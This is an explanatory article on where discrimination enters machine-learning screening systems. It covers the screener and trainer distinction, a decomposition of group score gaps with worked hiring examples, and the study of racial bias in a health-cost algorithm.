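# Screener and trainer in machine-learning classification, and where discrimination enters

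## What are the screener and the trainer?

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use machine learning to help decide whom to interview, who gets a loan, which patients enter a care programme and which defendants wait for trial at home. Such a system involves two algorithms, though people tend to speak of "the algorithm". The *screener* takes one person's characteristics and returns a score, usually a prediction of some outcome for that person. The *trainer* produces the screener from records of past cases. Both names come from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), a law-journal article on where discrimination enters these systems and how a court might find it.

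### One hiring case

For example, a real-estate company might keep a table of the salespeople it has hired, with a row for each worker. Four invented rows might look like this:

| Past worker | Schooling after high school (years) | Sales experience when hired (years) | First-year sales ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 71 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 93 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 75 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 122 |

The company gives several hundred such rows to a trainer, with the instruction to predict the last column from the two before it. The trainer compares possible weights for schooling and experience, measures how far each set of predictions falls from the recorded sales, and keeps the weights with the smallest error. Suppose it returns this formula:

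predicted sales = 40 + 6 × schooling + 10 × experience

That formula is the screener. It contains only three numbers and no records of the past workers. Two people apply. Ana has four years of college and three years of experience, so her score is 40 + 24 + 30 = 94. Ben has no college and six years of experience, so his score is 40 + 0 + 60 = 100. The company still has to decide how to use the scores. It chooses to interview everyone who scores 95 or above, so Ben gets an interview and Ana does not.

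Suppose the company then runs the trainer again on the same workers, but replaces first-year sales with average yearly sales over the first two years. If experienced hires start fast and the better-schooled catch up, the trainer might return 50 + 10 × schooling + 5 × experience. Ana now scores 105 and Ben 80, so the interview goes to Ana instead of Ben, even though the applicants and the cutoff are the same and nobody changed the screener by hand.

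Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a lawsuit against a company much like this one, where the women who apply tend to have more schooling and the men more experience. The expert witnesses find that the screener treats otherwise similar men and women alike, but that choosing first-year sales as the outcome to predict puts women at a disadvantage. A two-year measure might not, and the company might lose very little by using it. The dispute is then about why the company chose first-year sales.

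### Screener, trainer and decision rule

Write x for the recorded characteristics of one person. The screener is a function s, and s(x) is that person's score. The trainer is a function of another kind, because what it returns is itself a function:

s = T(sample, label, inputs, loss, family)

The *training sample* is the set of past cases. The *label* is the recorded value that the trainer learns to predict for each case, here a sales figure. The *inputs* are the characteristics that the builder makes available as possible predictors. The *loss* is a measure of how bad each error is; squaring the gap between prediction and label is a common choice, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The *family* is the collection of functions from which the trainer may pick, which in the hiring case means weighted sums of two inputs and elsewhere might mean decision trees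 or neural networks. With n past cases, labels yᵢ and inputs xᵢ, the simplest trainer returns the member of the family that minimises the average loss:

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, s(xᵢ))

In practice, trainers often add a penalty for complexity so that the function does not merely memorise the sample. The label and the loss together make up the *objective*, which the trainer optimises.

The label is easy to confuse with the *outcome of interest*, which is what the company or society actually cares about, such as being good at the job. Mullainathan (2019), one of the article's four co-authors, explained the difference in the talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* by saying that health is not a variable. A trainer can only predict a column in a table. On this view, a listener learns almost nothing from the phrase "hiring algorithm" without knowing which column the algorithm predicts.

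A separate step, the *decision rule*, turns scores into decisions. In the simplest case, the company picks a cutoff c and interviews everyone with s(x) ≥ c. Bail decisions in New York show how much the rule can change outcomes even when the screener stays the same. Mullainathan and co-authors trained a screener on past defendants and simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk, lowest first. The judges had released 74% of defendants, with a crime rate of 11.3%. Releasing the same share by predicted risk would have cut crime by about a quarter. Releasing people until crime reached the old 11.3% would instead have left about 40% fewer people in jail. The choice between these two rules, which Mullainathan called a moral one, is not part of the prediction.

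A decision rule can also be more elaborate than a single cutoff. A university could rank its black and white applicants on separate lists and work down each until it reached a target for diversity, without altering anyone's predicted grades. A manager's decision to override a score is also part of this step. The 2019 article often uses "screening rule" for the function that the trainer returns, which readers can easily mistake for the cutoff.

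### How people build a screener

Kleinberg and colleagues describe five steps. The builder collects a dataset, specifies the outcome to predict, decides which candidate inputs to make available, runs a procedure that finds the best predictor, and validates the result on cases the procedure did not use.

People control the start of this sequence. They decide which past workers make up the rows of the table and which facts about them are worth recording. They also have to choose a measurable outcome, recorded as a column, to represent the vague goal of "good workers". In the article's example, some police officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community. If the builder chooses arrests as the outcome, the department will end up favouring recruits who resemble its best arresters. Combining several outcomes into a productivity index still requires a choice,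 since someone has to set the weights.

Choosing the candidate inputs is also human work. The builder may construct new variables from old ones, such as body mass index from height and weight. The builder may also leave a variable out because the records measure it badly or because the law forbids its use.

In standard machine learning, the programmer supplies candidate factors, and at the fourth step the statistical relationships in the sample largely determine which of them enter the screener and with what weight. In police hiring, for example, if left-handed and right-handed officers performed equally well in the past, handedness drops out. If officers with college degrees did much better, the degree will probably be included. Kleinberg and colleagues report that people often ask who will write a police-hiring algorithm, whether that person has served on a force, and how anyone can know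 that the programmer will pick sensible factors, all of which assumes that the programmer makes the selection.

People still influence this step, though less visibly, by choosing the loss and the family of functions and deciding how much effort to put into the fitting. The five-step list has no separate entry for these choices.

Validation checks whether the screener has found a pattern that holds beyond the sample. The builder sets some cases aside, trains on the rest, and measures the errors on the cases set aside. The check works only if nobody has used those cases to build or choose the model. When Netflix ran a public contest for the best prediction model, it released one dataset for building and kept another back for judging. Teams with access to both could have tried model after model until one happened to fit the second dataset's quirks. An employer who builds a screener in-house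 seldom has an independent party to hold back data, so outsiders have to trust the builder. Validation also measures accuracy against the label, so a screener that predicts arrests very well will pass even if arrests were not a sensible thing to predict.

### The claim that the screener is a mechanical result

From this description, Kleinberg and colleagues draw their main thesis that once people have made their choices for the trainer, the screener is "mechanically the result" of those choices. By itself, it cannot add bias beyond what came in while people were building it. This is their response to critics of machine learning, who often fear that the algorithm could do anything, including unforeseen things that introduce bias. If they are right, anyone looking for discrimination should examine the choices people made.

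This claim can be tested, and the paper qualifies it. It says the choices have "essentially" determined the screener, and allows for two departures from normal practice. A builder could hide a line of code that lowers every woman's score, or could fit the model so carelessly that it serves some groups badly. In both cases, the paper argues, an outsider with the same data, label and inputs could run a separate training procedure and check whether its predictions were markedly better. The thesis would face a more serious problem if two honest runs with the same choices could produce screeners that treat groups differently.

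The article's wording shifts on whether the choice of training sample is part of the training procedure. Its main list of places where discrimination can arise has three headings: the outcome, the candidate predictors and the "training procedure", which includes the choice of training sample. An ordinary reader would take "procedure" to mean the fitting code. In other passages, Kleinberg and colleagues name the training sample itself as the third choice, and in one they describe applying a procedure *to* a set of training data. The difference matters when diagnosing a problem. Suppose an employer has hired hardly any women, and its screener predicts women's performance poorly. Under the three headings, this is bias from the training procedure, even though the code may have worked perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that people who learned from the same skewed records would probably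 form the same mistaken impressions. It is clearer to treat the sample and the fitting as separate ingredients.

The word "trainer" is similarly loose. The article describes the trainer as involving decisions about which cases to assemble, which outcome to predict and which predictors to consider. People make these decisions before any code runs. In the notation above, the decisions determine the inputs to T, which only optimises.

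### Where the account applies

The account covers *screening decisions*, in which someone selects people from a pool based on a prediction about them. Examples include hiring, lending, college admission and bail. In each, the decision-maker claims to care about a particular outcome, and it is uncertain which characteristics predict that outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues add two conditions. First, the organisation must make the decision many times, so that the trainer has enough cases to find a pattern, and the pattern must still hold for new people. Past credit-card applicants are a fair guide to future ones, but presidential elections supply only one case every four years, and the politics change in between. Second, the trainer, the screener and the training data must be fixed, stored objects that people can inspect later. Web search and online advertising often fail this condition because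 new data keep arriving and the trainer keeps producing new screeners, perhaps without anyone saving the old ones. When a listener raised this problem, Mullainathan replied that the written objective stays fixed even as the function changes, and that storage is easy outside extreme cases. His reply shows that the objective can still be inspected, but it is less help to anyone who needs to know which screener rejected a particular person on a particular day.

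Mullainathan also set a limit on the kind of decision, which is that a single measured variable must capture nearly everything the decision-maker cares about. Bail comes close to meeting this condition, because the law requires judges to consider only the risk of flight and, in some states, public safety. Parole does not meet it, since the risk of a new offence is one small part of what a parole board must weigh. Many hiring decisions probably lie between the two.

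### Two legal concepts and an earlier catalogue

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. It includes refusing to hire women because the employer dislikes working with them, because customers prefer men, or because sound statistics show that women leave the job sooner. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. If a police department requires recruits to run at a certain speed and this excludes more women than men, the department has to show that the speed matters for the job. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause covers only disparate treatment. Some civil rights statutes cover both kinds, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment.

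The legal status of disparate impact is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the federal employment guidelines on it unconstitutional (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which issued the guidelines, has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate-impact liability is also on its way to the Supreme Court.

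The 2019 article builds on *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, in which Barocas and Selbst (2016) examined data mining in the context of Title VII. They asked how each step of the process could disadvantage a protected group without anyone intending it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) counts five unintentional routes to discrimination in their account: how the builder defines the target, how people label the examples, how they collect them, which features they select, and proxies, which are inputs that closely track group membership. A sixth route, deliberate misuse, is intentional.

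All five concern the trainer's ingredients. An employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late has chosen a label, and if immigrants tend to live further from work, that label counts against them. Past assessments that undervalued some workers also corrupt the label. Skewed collection is a fault in the sample. Features that are too coarse, such as a college's reputation in place of an applicant's actual skills, are a fault in the inputs, as are proxies. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) lists seven sources of harm, including some that arise in deployment, after the trainer has finished.

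The distinction between a learning procedure and the function it produces is textbook machine learning. Kleinberg and colleagues gave the two separate names, the trainer and the screener, in a legal argument because they considered the distinction "important and often overlooked" (preprint, February 2019). They list much the same dangers as Barocas and Selbst, who had warned that the source of unintentional discrimination can be unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court, but they are more hopeful about proof. They argue that because a company can store each ingredient of the trainer and a court can demand it, discrimination should be easier to prove than with a human manager, provided the law requires companies to keep the records.

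Kleinberg and colleagues also claim that their list is complete, so that a group difference in average scores splits entirely into the trainer's contributions and a pre-existing difference in the true outcome. This claim is hardest to reconcile with the earlier catalogue in the case of proxies. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the EEOC, describes a company named Evolv, which found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Evolv left the variable out, knowing that distance can track race in segregated cities. Barocas and Selbst see such a model as a problem because it is "too good", meaning that it is accurate and shuts people out. For Kleinberg and colleagues, if quitting is the right thing to predict and distance really predicts it, the resulting gap is a disadvantage that existed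 before anyone built the trainer, and the trainer has added nothing to it.

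## How much of a score gap comes from each of the trainer's choices?

The claim that the list is complete depends on a single equation in the article's appendix. In it, Kleinberg and colleagues write the *score gap*, the difference between two groups' average scores, as the sum of four terms. Three are for the trainer's choices of outcome, inputs and training procedure, and the fourth is for the gap in the true outcome, which they call *structural disadvantage*. If the equation works as they intend, a company or a court could calculate how much of the score gap comes from each choice.

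### The equation

Let x be a complete description of an applicant, including facts that no employer writes down. A share p(x) of group A and a share q(x) of group B fit that description. For any function v that assigns a number to each description, define

D(v) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x)

This is the average of v in group A minus its average in group B. The appendix then uses five functions, which run from the ideal to the finished screener:

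- f gives the applicant's true output, which is the outcome of interest.
- g gives the measure that the builder uses in its place, which supplies the labels.
- r reduces the full description to the inputs that the builder makes available.
- h predicts g from those inputs as well as possible.
- t is the function that the trainer actually produces from its sample.

The applicant's score is t(r(x)), or (t∘r)(x) for short. The equation is

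D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

The equation holds because D(f), D(g) and D(h∘r) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only D(t∘r). Each bracket is the change in the gap at one step away from the ideal. The gap changes by D(g) − D(f) when the builder replaces true output with a recorded measure, by D(h∘r) − D(g) when the builder replaces the full description with a few inputs, and by D(t∘r) − D(h∘r) when the trainer has to estimate the predictor from limited data.

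Since D is a weighted sum, D(g) − D(f) equals D(g − f), the group difference in the label's average error. Label error therefore changes the gap only if its average differs between the groups. For example, overstating only group A's output by ten widens the gap by ten, but overstating everyone's output by ten doesn't change it.

The four terms would add up to the score gap with any functions, even if f were the applicants' shoe sizes, so the exact sum is not evidence about how algorithms behave. The split is informative only if f is the outcome that matters and h is a sensible benchmark. The appendix does not specify how to choose h. Below, h is the predictor with the smallest average squared error over all applicants, which is the natural reading.

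### A worked example

Suppose a company receives equal numbers of applications from groups A and B. A skilled worker produces 80 units and an unskilled worker 40. The company's recorded measure of output adds 10 units for anyone available in the evenings, perhaps because supervisors fill in the record and like people who will take the late shift. Within each group, availability is unrelated to skill or education. The screener's only input is whether the applicant attended a college in a published ranking.

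| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 60% | 50% |
| Available in the evenings | 80% | 50% |
| Attended a ranked college, among the skilled | 90% | 50% |
| Attended a ranked college, among the unskilled | 40% | 10% |
| Attended a ranked college, all applicants | 70% | 30% |

With squared error, the best prediction for applicants who look the same to the company is their average recorded output. Of all the applicants from ranked colleges, 79% are skilled and 71% are available in the evenings, so the best prediction is 40 + 0.79 × 40 + 0.71 × 10 = 78.7. Of the others, 31% are skilled and 59% are available, which gives 58.3. The company's trainer instead returns 80 for a ranked college and 55 otherwise, because it works from a limited sample of past workers who differ somewhat from the applicants.

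| Quantity | Average in A | Average in B | Gap | Added to the gap by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output, f | 64 | 60 | 4 | 4 (structural disadvantage) |
| Recorded measure, g | 72 | 65 | 7 | 3 (outcome) |
| Best prediction, h∘r | 72.58 | 64.42 | 8.16 | 1.16 (inputs) |
| Fitted score, t∘r | 72.5 | 62.5 | 10 | 1.84 (training procedure) |

The 10-point gap is thus 4 + 3 + 1.16 + 1.84. The trainer's choices account for 6 of those points, including 3 from the choice of label.

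The benchmark h also depends on who applies. If nine in ten applicants came from group A, the best pooled predictor would move to about 78.8 and 56.7. The inputs term would rise to 1.86 and the training term would fall to 1.14, even with the same fitted screener and the same make-up within each group.

### The order of the steps

A manager who reads the table would probably change the label first, since it accounts for 3 points, but changing it alone removes only 0.48 points. If the company trains on true output and keeps college as the only input, the best predictor gives 71.6 for applicants from ranked colleges and 52.4 for the rest. Because 70% of A and 30% of B attended ranked colleges, the gap is 0.4 × 19.2 = 7.68 points, compared with 8.16 under the old label.

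The label's effect was 3 points for an employer who could see everything about each applicant, but this employer sees only the college. The evening bonus can therefore affect the score only to the extent that people from ranked colleges are more often available, and the difference is small, 71% against 59%. This removes most of the bonus's effect on the gap, narrowing it by 2.52 points. The college variable also nearly doubles the gap in predicted skill, from 4 to 7.68, which widens the score gap by 3.68. The inputs term is the difference between the two, 1.16.

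It is just as legitimate to change the inputs first and the outcome afterwards. Write k for the best predictor of true output from the inputs. Then

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(k∘r) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(k∘r)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

and the same gap of 10 becomes 4 + 3.68 + 0.48 + 1.84. The inputs now look like the main problem and the label looks almost harmless. Kleinberg and colleagues give one order and do not argue for it over the other.

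Economists know this difficulty well. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) split group disparities differently, but they point out that their split also has more than one valid version and that the order may matter in practice. A common remedy is to average over the possible orders. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend such a method in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, based on the theory of how to share the gains of a joint project. Averaging the two orders above gives 1.74 for the outcome and 2.42 for the inputs. These averages favour neither order, but they do not answer the manager's question. Leaving training error aside, a better label would narrow the gap in the company's present system by 0.48.

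### Zero terms, negative terms and selection rates

Now suppose the company adds group membership to the inputs. If the trainer finds the best predictor, the inputs term is zero. Each prediction is then the average recorded output of applicants with the same inputs, who now all belong to the same group. The average prediction for each group therefore equals that group's average recorded output, which is 72 for A and 65 for B. The score gap falls from 8.16 to 7, the gap in g.

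In this case the change helps group B, whose average prediction rises from 64.42 to 65. A lower average outcome does not determine in advance which group gains. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), a theoretical paper on simplified predictors, shows that adding group membership works against the disadvantaged group under a strong condition of disadvantage. D(f) is only a difference in averages, and the paper also shows that a difference in average outcomes is too weak a condition for that result, because the disadvantaged group benefits in some such cases.

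Discrimination is possible even when the inputs term is zero. If group membership were the only input, every member of A would score 72 and every member of B would score 65, and the inputs term would again be zero. A company that hired from the top of the list would then take every applicant from A before considering anyone from B.

The terms can also be negative. If the trainer supplies no inputs, everyone must get the same score, 68.5, so the gap is zero and the equation is 0 = 4 + 3 − 7 + 0. A trainer that heavily penalizes complexity might return scores of 75 and 60 instead of 80 and 55, which would make the score gap 6 and the training term −2.16. The appendix calls each of the three trainer terms "additional bias", an odd name for a negative number, particularly when it is negative because the screener has less information. Positive and negative terms can offset each other, so there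 can be large errors in opposite directions even when the score gap is small.

The equation describes average scores, but applicants care about being selected. With a cutoff of 70, the fitted screener selects 70% of A and 30% of B. The best predictor h and the predictor trained on true output select the same people, because all three put applicants from ranked colleges above 70 and everyone else below it. At this cutoff, the label and the training error don't affect who gets the job, although together they account for 4.84 points of the score gap in the original order. An employer who could see true output and used the same cutoff would select 60% of A and 50% of B. Using college as the only input therefore accounts for the entire widening of the selection gap from 10 percentage points to 40, even though this choice has the smallest share of the score gap in the original split.

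### The 2020 version

A year later, three of the four authors returned to the question with the economist Ashesh Rambachan. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, present the split as the kind of accounting exercise that economists often start from when they see a disparity in hiring. They write the measured outcome as the outcome of interest plus a measurement error, Ỹ = Y* + Δ, and divide the gap in average predictions into three parts:

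gap = (difference in average Y*) + (difference in average Δ) + (difference in estimation error)

The gap between the groups' average scores is the sum of the *base-rate*, *measurement-error* and *estimation-error* differences. A group's estimation error is its average prediction minus its average measured outcome. In the worked example, this is 72.5 − 72 = 0.5 for group A and 62.5 − 65 = −2.5 for group B, so the 10-point gap consists of a base-rate difference of 4, a measurement-error difference of 3 and an estimation-error difference of 3.

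The base-rate difference is the structural disadvantage term in the 2019 appendix, and the measurement-error difference is the outcome term. Estimation error combines the effects of the inputs and the training procedure, which shortens the formula but hides a practical distinction between the two. Rambachan and colleagues suggest investing in better training data and in a better proxy for the outcome. In the example, an unlimited and perfectly representative sample would change the scores from 80 and 55 to 78.7 and 58.3, removing 1.84 of the 3 points of estimation error. To remove the other 1.16, the company would need to know more about its applicants than where they went to college.

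The 2019 version keeps those two apart but reports only differences between groups, so a reader cannot see which group's scores are wrong. The separate errors are 0.5 and −2.5, so the estimation problem is almost entirely that group B's scores are too low. The 2019 appendix also assumes that a long enough description of a person determines their true output, so luck plays no part, while the 2020 formula uses averages of an uncertain outcome.

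Neither version separates an unrepresentative sample from careless fitting or includes the decision rule. The 2020 version also has the same problem with order, since its measurement-error difference of 3 is again much more than the company would gain by correcting the label and retraining on college alone.

### The dispute over structural disadvantage

D(f) is the most disputed term in the equation. Kleinberg and colleagues want it included because they see regulating discrimination as a problem of attribution. Groups that attend schools with fewer resources may on average submit weaker college applications. The poverty rate among black Americans is twice that of whites, and the average black household has about a seventh of the net worth of the average white household. They argue that it would be remarkable if such differences had no effect on average outcomes, and that any well-calibrated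 predictor will then show a gap. Changing a university's algorithm does not improve the schools its applicants attended. On policy, Rambachan and colleagues likewise conclude that changes to the algorithm can address measurement and estimation error, while base-rate differences may need action on their earlier causes.

The gap in f may still be unfair. The 2019 article accepts that the underlying reality may itself be a product of discrimination, and that society might want to adjust predictions or decisions to counteract it. It treats this as a separate task from removing the bias that the algorithm's builders introduced.

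Taking true outcomes into account can make a disparity look larger. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, studied 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. When the researchers compared people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon, the gap grew from 13 or 14 percentage points to about 15, because the white people whom officers stopped were on average more likely to be armed. Officers find out about weapons only when they frisk someone, so the risk estimates are uncertain, but the researchers calculate that the gap would still be more than 7.5 points even with a large allowance for error. These were human decisions and the method differs from the appendix's, but both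 methods separate real differences in the outcome from differences in treatment.

The objection to D(f) is that real differences in the outcome may have discriminatory causes. Bohren and colleagues argue that anyone who measures discrimination has to decide what makes two people "equally qualified", and that this choice determines which disparities count. If the standard is current productivity, a gap that arises from differences in productivity does not count. If it is productivity on entering the labour market, unequal treatment since then counts, including any harm it did to a worker's skills. If the standard is a constant, so that everyone is equally qualified by definition, the whole gap counts. Choosing current productivity means setting D(f) aside. That choice has some legal support because, as Bohren and colleagues note, it matches disparate-impact law's allowance for business necessity.

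In one experiment, Bohren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups and let them choose how much effort to make. Two companies then paid each participant according to a noisy signal of that effort. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort, and the other treated both groups alike. Participants who expected the lower pay worked less, so they also earned less from the company that treated both groups alike. For that company, the gap in f was real, and an accurate screener would have found it. But because the groups were random, the whole gap resulted from discrimination by the other company. The researchers call this *technological* systemic discrimination, meaning that unequal treatment elsewhere has changed what people produce.

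Structural disadvantage can include disparities for which the employer is responsible. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss a firm whose hostile workplace lowers the productivity of the women it hires. If f is productivity at the firm as it now is, the women's lower output counts as structural disadvantage, even though the firm caused it. If f is what the women would produce at a decent workplace, the same shortfall is an error that the firm's records introduced. They also describe a firm whose white salespeople sell more because customers prefer to buy from white people. The difference in sales is real, so it belongs to D(f), but preferring white applicants for this reason is still disparate treatment.

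There is a further problem even for someone who accepts current productivity as the standard. D(f) is a benchmark, the gap that a perfectly informed screener would show, and it can be several times larger than the contribution that true differences make to the actual scores. In the worked example D(f) is 4, but the difference in skill accounts for only about 1 point of the 10-point score gap, which leaves about 9 points, rather than 6, for unequal treatment of equals. Skilled applicants score 77.5 on average if they are from A and 67.5 if they are from B. Among the unskilled, the averages are 65 and 57.5. People with identical true output therefore differ by 10 points or by 7.5, depending on skill, and averaging these over the make-up of either group gives about 9. The difference in skill contributes so little because the screener sees only college, so its scores reflect skill only weakly.

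Everything above also assumes that people agree on f. Jung and colleagues, whose method also needs a defined outcome, concede that the right outcome is often unclear in college admissions, because admissions officers care about several things that are hard to quantify. Rambachan and colleagues add that a firm and society may want different outcomes from the same system, as when an insurer cares about costs and the public about health. In the worked example, the company could announce that evening availability is part of being a good worker. True output would then be the recorded measure by definition, and the split would become 7 + 0 + 1.16 + 1.84. Three points of bias would be reclassified as structural disadvantage without any change to the applicants, the screener or the scores. We cannot tell from the equation whether the announcement is honest, so Kleinberg and colleagues would look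 at the company's past performance reviews and promotions to see whether it had ever valued availability before.

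## What happens when the trainer is given the wrong outcome or a biased label?

A trainer fits whatever column the builder gives it, so a fault in that column passes into the scores. The builder has picked a *wrong target* if the column accurately records the wrong thing, such as what patients cost when the hospital wants to know how sick they are. The column is a *mismeasured label* if the builder picked the right thing but people record it differently for different groups, as when managers rate equally good workers unequally, or police arrest some offenders more readily than others.

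### How each fault moves the score

In the notation of Rambachan and colleagues, the label is Ỹ = Y* + Δ, the outcome of interest plus an error. With squared error and a large sample, the score for people with inputs x is their average label:

s(x) = E[Ỹ | x] = E[Y* | x] + E[Δ | x]

Here E[· | x] means the average among people with inputs x. If the average error is the same for all inputs, every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking does not change. The ranking can go wrong when the error varies with something the inputs reveal.

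Predicting the wrong outcome can lead to discrimination even when every figure in the records is correct. Suppose a hospital spends $3,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $2,400 on each condition of a black patient, because black patients get less care. A white patient with four conditions and a black patient with five both cost $12,000. A perfect predictor of cost gives them the same score, although the black patient is sicker. The hospital would have to predict something other than cost to fix this, because the cost records are already accurate.

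As an example of a mismeasured label, suppose that all of a company's workers perform equally well, at 70 points, but managers rate everyone in group B ten points too low. The groups are the same size. The inputs omit group but include whether a person lives in a certain district, which is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A. The average rating is 62 in the district and 68 elsewhere, and these averages become the scores. Group B then averages 63.2 and group A 66.8. The gap would be the full ten points if the inputs identified group perfectly, but if they carried no information about group, everyone would score 65 and the managers' bias would not affect the ranking.

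Validation doesn't reveal either fault because it only checks scores against the label. Patients with a predicted cost of $12,000 go on to cost $12,000, and workers from the district have an average rating of 62. Checking each group separately can also mislead. The screener scores group B 6.8 points too low on average, but an auditor who trusted the ratings would conclude that it scores the group too high, because group B's scores average 63.2 and its ratings average 60.

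### The health-cost algorithm

The best-documented case of a trainer being given the wrong outcome comes from American health care. Many hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial screeners to find the patients who will need the most care. By industry estimates, these screeners score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

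Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of these screeners using its scores, inputs and label, along with the patients' later medical records. Such access is rare for a commercial product. Mullainathan, who helped to name the screener and the trainer, co-wrote the paper. It does not name the developer, but Senator Ron Wyden (2024) identified it at a Senate hearing as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

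The sample consisted of 43,539 white and 6,079 black insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

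The researchers compared the health of black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers estimated from earlier medical studies that the difference in blood pressure alone implied 7.6% higher mortality, and that the difference in diabetes severity implied 30% higher mortality.

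To measure the effect on places in the programme, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year the score was supposed to predict, so 46.5% shows the size of the disparity, but a real screener could not be expected to reach it.

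The label was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year, and the screener predicted cost with little racial bias. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate how ill black patients were. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, and more of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat black patients.

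An auditor who looked only at average scores would have seen a slight advantage for Black patients, the group the screener was harming. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, and white patients' was at the 50th. Black patients had 58% more active conditions on average but cost only 12% more, so the cost label removed most of a real difference in need. In the decomposition, the gap in the true outcome is large, and the outcome term has the opposite sign.

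An earlier abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), distinguishes choosing the wrong outcome from mismeasurement. The insurers' cost figures were right, and predicting cost made sense for an insurer, though not for a public that cares about health. The choice even partly fit the manufacturer's public aim, since care-management programmes exist in part to save money.

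### Retraining on other labels

If the label caused the disparity, changing only the label should change who gets a place. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three screeners in the same way on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. None used race. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients whom each screener scored highest.

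| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of black patients in the high-scoring group. That group then accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs (18.2% instead of 18.7%). These programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital would seem to lose little by making the change.

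The number of chronic conditions, though a better target, is also an imperfect label. It includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the counts understate the disparity.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the sample, the inputs and the training process, but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, without anyone editing the screener or correcting for race. This is good evidence for the claim by Kleinberg and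 colleagues that people should look for discrimination in the choices made for the trainer.

Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients, Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Doctors at the hospital in the study had such information, and the researchers measured its effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rates as the doctors, would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors' judgement therefore corrected very little of the disparity at this hospital, though other hospitals may have done better.

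### Since 2019

The study led to a good deal of work with hospitals, including an initiative that a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school started in November 2019 to help health systems examine their algorithms. According to Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay*, the fault is often the same, a badly chosen label. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, therefore advises organisations to start by defining what an ideal algorithm would predict, before they look at what theirs predicts. Researchers have also looked for ways to compare labels with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a method on the same health-cost problem and found that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

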